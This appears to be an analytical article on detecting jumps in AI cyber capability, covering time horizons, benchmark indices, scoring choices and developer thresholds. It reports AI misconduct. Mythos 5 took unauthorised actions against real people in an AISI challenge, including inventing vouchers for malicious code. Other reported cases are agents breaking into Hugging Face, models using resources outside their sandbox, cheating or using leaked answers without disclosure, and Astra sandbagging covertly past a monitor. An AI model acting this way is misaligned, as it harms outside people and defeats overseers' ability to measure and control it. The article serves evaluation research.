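The Opus figures come from IAPS, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Only the 35% and 43% figures are directly comparable. For both, Anthropic had an investigator model examine readouts of Claude's internal states, and counted a transcript only if the readouts linked evaluation awareness to something the model did. Even so, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no indication of how, or how much, awareness changed the behaviour.

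The 96% figure does not apply directly to capability tests. An alignment evaluation is meant to show what a model chooses to do when it could misbehave. If the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the result is misleading. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they strengthened it.

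A model can usually tell that a capture-the-flag task is a test or competition, because the instructions are to find a secret string, which is rarely asked for elsewhere. Recognising this does not help it break a cipher that it could not otherwise break. To distort the score, the model would also need to have a reason to do badly, such as a belief that a high score would lead to restrictions, or to find a weakness in the test that let it raise its score unfairly. The 96% does not measure how often either happens.

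A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be able to tell a test from real use. If it also considered this in 96% of ordinary conversations, it would have no special ability to recognise an evaluation. To measure recognition, testers also need the rate of false alarms in real use.

Awareness of being tested doesn't push behaviour in a consistent direction. In some transcripts of Mythos 5.1, the internal readouts suggested that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, yet it complied. In others, it behaved well without mentioning its suspicion. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to internal states because a model's awareness does not always appear in its written reasoning.

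A model can act less carefully in a hacking test if it believes that nothing in the test is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI capture-the-flag challenge. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Belief in a simulation therefore does not fully explain its behaviour, and the researchers recommend treating such conduct as evidence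 of a real alignment failure.

Sometimes the testers had given the model false information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

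### When a change in honesty looks like a change in ability

Sandbagging or cheating distorts the measurement of a jump more when the amount varies between generations than when it stays the same. The scores in this invented table are percentages of tasks.

| What changed | Old model's score | New model's score | Measured change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model stops cheating | 40 + 15 = 55 | 55 | 0 | +15 |
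| New model starts cheating | 40 | 40 + 15 = 55 | +15 | 0 |
| New model stops sandbagging | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 | +20 | 0 |
| New model starts sandbagging | 40 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 0 | +20 |

The first row is the most plausible for the models of late 2026. Unlike Sol, Astra left the decoys alone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its sandbox, including when the task was otherwise impossible. If undetected cheating affected any comparison within these pairs, it probably made the improvement look smaller. Leaked answers are an exception, because Mythos 5.1 used them without disclosure at least as often as Mythos 5 did.

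A change in how often a model complies can have a similar effect. In another part of AISI's December research, models had to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate falls to about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 14% of the time would look almost as capable by that measure, but far less capable by AISI's, which excludes refusals. AISI's measure is probably the better guide to ability.

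Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which they catch a model cheating. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, solves 30 properly, cheats successfully on 20 and fails 50. Its score is 50% if the cheats count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the testers leave them out. The model might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly, so its real ability is between 30% and 50%. A successor that solves 45 tasks without cheating could be anywhere from 15 points better to 5 points worse. To find out, the testers would have to close the loophole and run the 20 tasks again.

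## How can a jump be told from fast, steady progress?

A new model will usually outscore an old one, even with identical harnesses, generous budgets and honest models. To compare that rise with the earlier trend, testers need a scale that covers several generations. A single benchmark rarely stays useful that long, so testers have tried measuring tasks by how long a human expert would need, and combining many benchmarks into one index.

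### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. To use this, testers estimate the expert time for each task, run the model on every task several times, and fit a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of expert time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes a chosen success rate. In a March 2026 analysis of its method, METR (2026) gives the curve as

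ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If the 50% horizon h is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when β is 1 and two hours when β is 2. On METR's software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour, so a horizon can't be interpreted without its success rate.

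A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on a task. It also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always solved a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

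AISI applies the method to its suite of short hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model gets only 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what recent models can do but keeps results comparable over time. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made separate estimates using 50% horizons, with the help of ten security professionals. A horizon that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year.

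| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, models since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Whether a model looks like a jump can depend on which trend it is compared with. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and its successor, released four months later, has a horizon of two hours. If horizons had been doubling every 8 months, the successor is four months early. If they had been doubling every 4.7 months, it is only about three weeks early.

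AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded both of its trends, so the result doesn't depend on which trend is used. It doesn't depend on any single earlier model either, since leaving any one out moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also made that estimate before it reported on either new model. Fitting a line afterwards, with the new models included, shifts it towards them and makes the jump look smaller.

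### What happens beyond the longest task

The longest task in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Results like these provide almost no evidence of the task length at which success should fall. If a model occasionally fails short tasks but never long ones, the best-fitting curve may be nearly flat. A flat curve above 80% never reaches 80%, so the estimated horizon is infinite. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate horizons.

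Six tasks are also a small sample of the work that takes an expert a day. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of being able to solve all six (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), and rerunning the same six does not reduce this uncertainty. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that the two models beat the trend, but they are a poor measure of how far.

METR reached the same limit a little earlier with Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy." Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If that figure is treated as exact, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies that the horizon doubled every two months, the low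 end implies almost no progress, and the high end implies a doubling about every three weeks.

When a model's estimated time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in a suite, the estimate can fall even if the model's results improve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

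The expert times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to test the effect of this uncertainty. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

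The trend is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor. If experts need twice as long as recorded, the old and new models' horizons both double, and the ratio between them stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. For example, METR may have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the available data. If METR did, the longest tasks are longer than recorded, and the newest models have improved faster than the chart shows.

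### Epoch AI's combined index

A combined index needs no human times. Epoch AI put about fifteen cyber benchmarks on one scale, using a method close to the item response theory described earlier for single tasks. In its basic form, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × (C − d),

where q is the model's score as a share of the highest score the benchmark allows. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together.

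Two models that took different tests can still be compared if a third model took both. Suppose model A scores 30% on an old benchmark and model B scores 80%. On a newer, harder benchmark, B scores 10% and model C scores 40%. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, B is 2.2 units above A and C is 1.8 units above B, which puts C 4.0 units above A. If a poor harness lowers B's score on the new benchmark, the estimate of C's lead over A will be too large.

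Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index from early 2025 onwards. On that line, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared in November 2026. It appeared in April, about 7 months early, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months early, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The answer depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Most of them measure exploit building, where Mythos Preview improved most, and only one is explicitly about defence. Epoch AI says much of the model's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test, SCONE-bench. An index made in early April could not have included ExploitBench or ExploitGym, which appeared in May. It would have relied more on tests where Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum, and would probably have shown a smaller lead.

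The size of a jump on SCONE-bench also depends heavily on the choice of score. Measured in simulated dollars, Mythos Preview's lead over the next best model equals only about two and a half weeks of progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI uses the share of contracts that a model exploits, and Mythos Preview's perfect score on that measure adds to its lead on the index. The perfect score comes from a written remark that the model exploited every vulnerability tested, while most of the other scores come from a chart, so the scores may not all cover the same contracts.

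The assumed maximum score has little effect on how the two models compare on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's creators privately told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws probably allow code execution, so the index uses a maximum of 65%. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, both far below that maximum. Mythos Preview's odds of success are 1.4 times GPT-5.5's with a maximum of 65%, and between 1.4 and 1.5 times with a maximum of 50% or 100%.

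The assumed maximum score matters much more when models score close to it. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% after correction. The ratio of their odds is 2.0 if the maximum is 95%, as Epoch AI assumes, but 2.6 if it is 90% and 6.3 if it is 85%. ExploitGym will have the same problem if Epoch AI adds GPT-6 Astra to the index, because Astra scored 42.4% on OpenAI's version.

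Epoch AI's index and AISI's time horizons both use AISI's puzzles, so their agreement is not fully independent. But both spring models are also above trend on AISI's time horizons, which do not use ExploitBench, ExploitGym or the cyber ranges. The choice of benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump, though it could account for some of the 7 months.

### Can the way of scoring create a jump?

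Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps come from the choice of metric. Earlier work had reported abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In arithmetic, for example, models seemed to improve suddenly when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but the same models improved smoothly with size when close answers earned partial credit. The three researchers also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a stricter metric.

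A simulated network attack resembles a long sum in this respect. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's range The Last Ones, and one failure ends it. If a model succeeds at each step independently with the same probability s, its chance of completing the attack is s³².

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
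| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the second and third rows, success per step rises by only 3 points, while the chance of completion rises by 33. Testers who saw only the completion rate might report a jump even though the model had improved at its usual pace.

Real results roughly follow this pattern. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports AISI's July figures on the same 32-step range for Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and for the leading American models. The table adds the two models from AISI's April tests. Its third column gives the completions that the independent-step formula predicts from the average number of steps.

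| Model | Average steps | Predicted completions (of 10) | Actual completions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Leading American models, July | 28.5 | 8.0 | 6 to 7 |

Every model completed the attack less often than the formula predicts. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, since each model had ten attempts, but a few unusually hard steps late in the attack would have the same effect. Such steps would keep the completion rate near zero for longer as models improve, then make it rise more steeply. By the formula, the failure rate per step fell from about 4.7% for Opus 4.6 to 2.4% for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint, which is a clear improvement but less striking than the description "the first model to complete the attack".

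The jump in completions matters even if this argument is right. An attacker needs completions, so if the completion rate rises from 3% to 52%, the danger has jumped whether or not the underlying skill has. If skill rises smoothly, though, testers can predict the jump by tracking the success rate per step.

A long chain also cannot turn any small improvement into a large jump. For a reasonably reliable model, the failure rate per step is roughly −ln(P)/n, where P is the chance of completing the attack and n is the number of steps. When we compare two models on the same attack, n cancels out. On Zero Energy, the results from AISI put GPT-5.6 Sol's true completion rate below about 22%, if it made twelve attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra's above about 78%. Then

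ln(0.22) / ln(0.78) ≈ 6,

so Astra's failure rate per step was at most about a sixth of Sol's, however many steps the attack needed. If Sol instead failed at one particular obstacle, the improvement might be confined to a single skill. Either way, scoring by completion exaggerates an improvement that must already have been large.

Hacking ability has no natural unit, which makes a jump hard to tell from fast, steady progress. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better, and someone who chooses the scale after seeing the scores can make almost any rising series look smooth. Testers can guard against this by choosing the scale and the trend line before they see the new model's results.

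### How much could be chance?

In AISI's May results on The Last Ones, the later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed three of ten. The usual way to check such a small difference is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of nine completions as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the two models at least this unevenly. The result is a two-sided p-value of about 0.37. This is slightly more cautious than assuming that both models complete 45% of attempts, which gives a probability of about a quarter.

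A result like that does not show that the models are equal either. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) uses AISI's earlier figure for GPT-5.5, two completions in ten attempts, to argue that a second developer had already reached Mythos Preview's class of capability and that restricting one model therefore gains little time. The two completions prove that GPT-5.5 can finish the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. It might rarely succeed, or it might be nearly as reliable as the later Mythos Preview appeared to be.

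Testers would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so at that price all 84 attempts would cost about $7,000.

Luck is a far less likely explanation for the gap on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times and Sol had no successes. If Sol made twelve attempts, chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times.

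Chance can also mislead people who watch many models. If ten new models are exactly on trend and each has a 5% chance of appearing well above it, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will, and that one will attract the most attention. This is a good reason to check a surprising score on a second test before calling it a jump. Chance is not a good explanation for Mythos Preview, which led on several tests run by different people.

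METR (2026) advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest.

### An isolated break or a faster trend?

AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "some of the largest jumps in AI cyber capability" it had observed, but in May it could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. If progress returned to its old pace after April, later models should stay about 7 months ahead of Epoch AI's old trend line, or lose some of that lead. If the pace had doubled, the lead should grow by one month every month and reach about 14 months by mid-November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

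Neither AISI's May estimate nor Epoch AI's June index includes GPT-5.6 Sol or the Astra models, so the evidence after June comes from separate tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, released in June, put it only modestly above Mythos Preview on exploit building, which at first suggested a return to normal. But OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, released later that month, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The old trend predicted no second model at that level before November.

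On Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage attacks, the best score was 29.2% in April, for Mythos Preview, and 36.7% in June, for Mythos 5. In September, Irregular reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4 from April to June (about 18% a month) and 2.5 from June to September (about 36% a month). The benchmark has only ten scenarios, so the apparent acceleration could easily be noise. The scores also include no model from before April, so they do not show that progress was faster than before. But they also don't show the slowdown that would be expected after April if that month's jump were an isolated break.

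Part of OpenAI's jump in September was catching up. Astra's odds of success were 3.9 times those of its own predecessor, Sol, but only 2.5 times those of Mythos 5, the best earlier model. A developer that falls behind and then recovers will show a larger jump in its own series than the field as a whole does. To measure the pace of the field, testers should compare each new model with the best earlier one from any developer.

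Release dates can also make steady progress look uneven. A trend line accounts for long gaps between releases, but not for how long a finished model waits inside the company. Suppose earlier models waited four months between the end of training and release, and a new one waited only one. The new model would appear three months ahead of trend even if training had progressed at the old pace. This may have happened with Mythos Preview, because a release to selected partners probably takes less preparation than a public launch. It could explain all of a 3-month lead, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval. To explain the full 7 months, earlier models would have had to wait more than 7 months, which seems unlikely in such a competitive market. OpenAI's delays to Astra in the summer had the opposite effect, making that model look less far ahead than it was.

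A lasting change of pace has happened before. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Mythos Preview also improved in general ability, not just in hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates by eye that it scored about 8 points higher on a general index than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

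The same article shows how uncertain a new trend is when it is estimated from only a few models. If the faster period starts with Opus 4.5, the general index sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it starts with Opus 4.6, the new pace is 67.4 points a year. Moving the start by one model, or less than three months, more than doubles the estimate because the faster period contains so few models.

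The evidence up to December favours a faster trend over a one-off jump. Two developers reached roughly the same level within three months of each other, months ahead of the old trend, and Astra then improved substantially on both. The size of the speed-up is still unknown. A change in release timing probably explains some of the April lead, but it would not explain why the best scores kept rising afterwards.

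Newer measurements have not settled the rate, partly because the tests are becoming less reliable. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon on software tasks in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more such attempts than for any public model it had tested in its standard harness. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

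## How do developers look for a jump before release?

Developers test a new model mainly to find out whether it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company has described and for which it has promised extra protection. A model can cross a threshold without a jump, but a jump can take it past one that its predecessor was far below, which leaves the developer little time to prepare.

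### Thresholds for hacking ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of these conditions:

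- With the right tools, it can find zero-days and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

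OpenAI tests models during development and again before release. It relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and occasionally checks them with deeper investigations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold is vague, because AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything. It also calls the Critical threshold "extremely high". OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared one Critical less than seven months later.

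Other companies' rules are hard to compare with OpenAI's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the policies of three companies. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The expected harm depends on conditions in the world as well as on the model, so a model could meet OpenAI's description of High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

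Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy named cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but its policy doesn't require it to act on the results. It held back Mythos Preview anyway, so a company can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders then have no commitment to hold it to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic also softened its commitment to pause development, and that in August it was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber abilities.

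Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of twelve published safety policies, nine of which included rules on how often to test.

To put the different thresholds on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The number of attempts depends on who can use the model, so the same score can justify different release decisions. By one rough estimate, releasing a model like Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of expected harm a year only if restrictions cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow. Many of the inputs to that estimate are illustrative guesses, so the percentage could be far off.

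### Showing an ability and ruling it out

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states that a verified success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers instead choose an easier task that any model with that ability should manage, and show that the new model fails it. In 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking.

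This stops working once models without the dangerous ability pass the easier task as often as models with it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has the ability, and that a model with it would pass 95% of the time. If models without it pass 40% of the time, a failure lowers the developer's estimate to about 1%, and a pass raises it to about 21%. A few generations later, models without the ability also pass 95% of the time, so the test is saturated and the estimate stays at 10% whether the new model passes or fails.

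The argument also fails if the model could have passed but didn't, because of a poor harness, a refusal or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Sandbagging may be getting harder to spot. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning flagged nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. Nobody found Astra doing this unprompted, but a low score from a model like Astra is less reassuring than the same score from Sol.

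OpenAI's framework requires testers to overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. The company already does something similar for refusals in biology tests. Astra scored 63% on one test with a cut-off of 80%, but would have scored 90% if every refusal counted as correct. OpenAI therefore treats the model as above the cut-off.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

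OpenAI acted on Astra before it had proof that the model was dangerous. The table shows how the evidence and the decisions developed.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Pause some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | A few days of internal tests and expert assessments | Declare that Critical could not be ruled out; pause Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
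| 18 August | Still preliminary | Keep the largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | Restart a large training run |
| 1 September | Exploits for recent flaws, two zero-days, attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Designate Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Tests of the safeguards | Release Astra, with its advanced cyber abilities restricted |

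On 7 August, OpenAI had only preliminary results. Its older tests could not have ruled out a sharp jump, because they were too easy for Astra. By September, the company had retired both its capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench as saturated. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US administration about the delay.

How much these results contributed to the training pause is less clear. OpenAI's September account links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company also cited Astra's Critical risk and described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Smaller-scale training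 and testing continued while the largest run stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause therefore doesn't clearly show what a capability test alone would make a developer do.

OpenAI suspected contamination in Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, so the score alone could not show whether the model's hacking ability had jumped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The results on newer flaws, including two zero-days, were more convincing.

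OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on widely used, hardened software. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but did not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

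These successes are strong evidence of ability, but they do not quite match the threshold's wording, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. OpenAI describes two successes and does not say how many targets it tried. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore had to generalise from a few cases. That seems reasonable for a safety threshold, since missing a danger could do far more harm than the delay caused by a false alarm. The second condition, about whole attacks, gained stronger support in December, when AISI reported that Astra had solved its Zero Energy range.

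OpenAI reports no equivalent run with Sol, so the expert tests also did not measure a jump. The evidence of a jump came from benchmarks run on both models, including a new internal one with 22 challenges, of which Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards strong enough to release the model two days after calling it Critical. In a test of building demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

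### Which version, and when?

A developer can miss a jump by testing too early in training. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the same as GPT-5.5, so anyone who tested only that checkpoint would have judged the two models equal.

Mixing up checkpoints can also distort later comparisons. Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and six complete attacks in ten runs. The average comes from the first checkpoint, which completed three attacks, but the six completions come from a later one. At 32 steps each, six complete attacks account for 192 steps. An average of 22 would then leave only 28 steps for the other four runs, or seven each, whereas the first checkpoint's failed runs averaged about 18.

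Testing only the final version can come too late, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased research model. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another model, built for long tasks, that failed in new ways when staff began using it. Pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access.

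OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. An Astra-based model must now pass an alignment test before staff use it, and its use is then restricted for a period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. However, an alignment test checks how a model behaves, so it cannot replace a capability test at the same point.

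Continuous monitoring covers some of the time between tests. OpenAI's monitors examine the actions and reasoning of its strongest models when they use tools, and staff must pause the work if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running these models. Monitoring can reveal an ability that no test was designed to find, but only if the model uses it.

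### A common trigger for every company

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum threshold, so that companies do not each choose their own. The lowest level is a complete attack on The Last Ones. A company would run a model a number of times announced in advance, with 100 million tokens per run and a fixed harness. If the completion rate were distinguishable from zero, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards. Higher levels would cover finding vulnerabilities independently and attacking hardened networks.

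They define "distinguishable from zero" with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of putting cautious limits on a success rate. The trigger fires if the lower limit is above zero, which they say stops the decision from depending on one lucky run. It does not. With one success in n runs, the lower limit of a 95% interval is the rate p for which

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.

The lower limit on the success rate is above zero after any success. With one success in ten runs, for example, it is about 0.25%. A rule that requires a lower limit above zero is therefore met whenever the model completes the task at least once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would meet it in 40% of ten-run tests and 87% of forty-run tests.

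Requiring the lower limit to exceed 5% would make the rule depend less on luck. The table applies both versions to published results.

| Model | Completions | Lower limit | Above zero? | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% | no | no |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | no | no |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 2.5% | yes | no |
| GPT-5.5, second report | 3 of 10 | 6.7% | yes | yes |
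| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 6.7% | yes | yes |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% | yes | no |
| Leading American models, July | 6 to 7 of 10 | 26% to 35% | yes | yes |

The stricter rule also has a problem, because a single run would decide whether GPT-5.5 passes or fails. Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the cut-off partly because any other value is harder to defend. One verified completion is a sensible trigger for a safety alarm because it proves that the model can finish the attack, and the confidence limit adds nothing to that proof.

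The trigger would have worked well in the spring of 2026, separating Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from all earlier models. It would still have lagged behind OpenAI, which began treating a model as High in February, before any model had completed the range. By July the leading models were completing the range most of the time, and GPT-6 Astra has since beaten a much harder network. The trigger can't detect the next jump if every new frontier model sets it off.

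The proposed next level became outdated even faster. It relies on CyberGym, which Anterola and colleagues describe as unsaturated, with a best score of about 20%, but Anthropic had reported 83% for Mythos Preview three months earlier. Zero Energy would have been a better test for the top level, but the Astra models have already saturated it. A shared trigger therefore needs somebody to keep building harder tests, and a rule for when to switch to them.

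Nobody can enforce such a trigger yet. Anterola and colleagues note that California's AI safety law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all companies.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Tests without safeguards can affect people outside the test, as happened when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models in late July, and agents took 19 such actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

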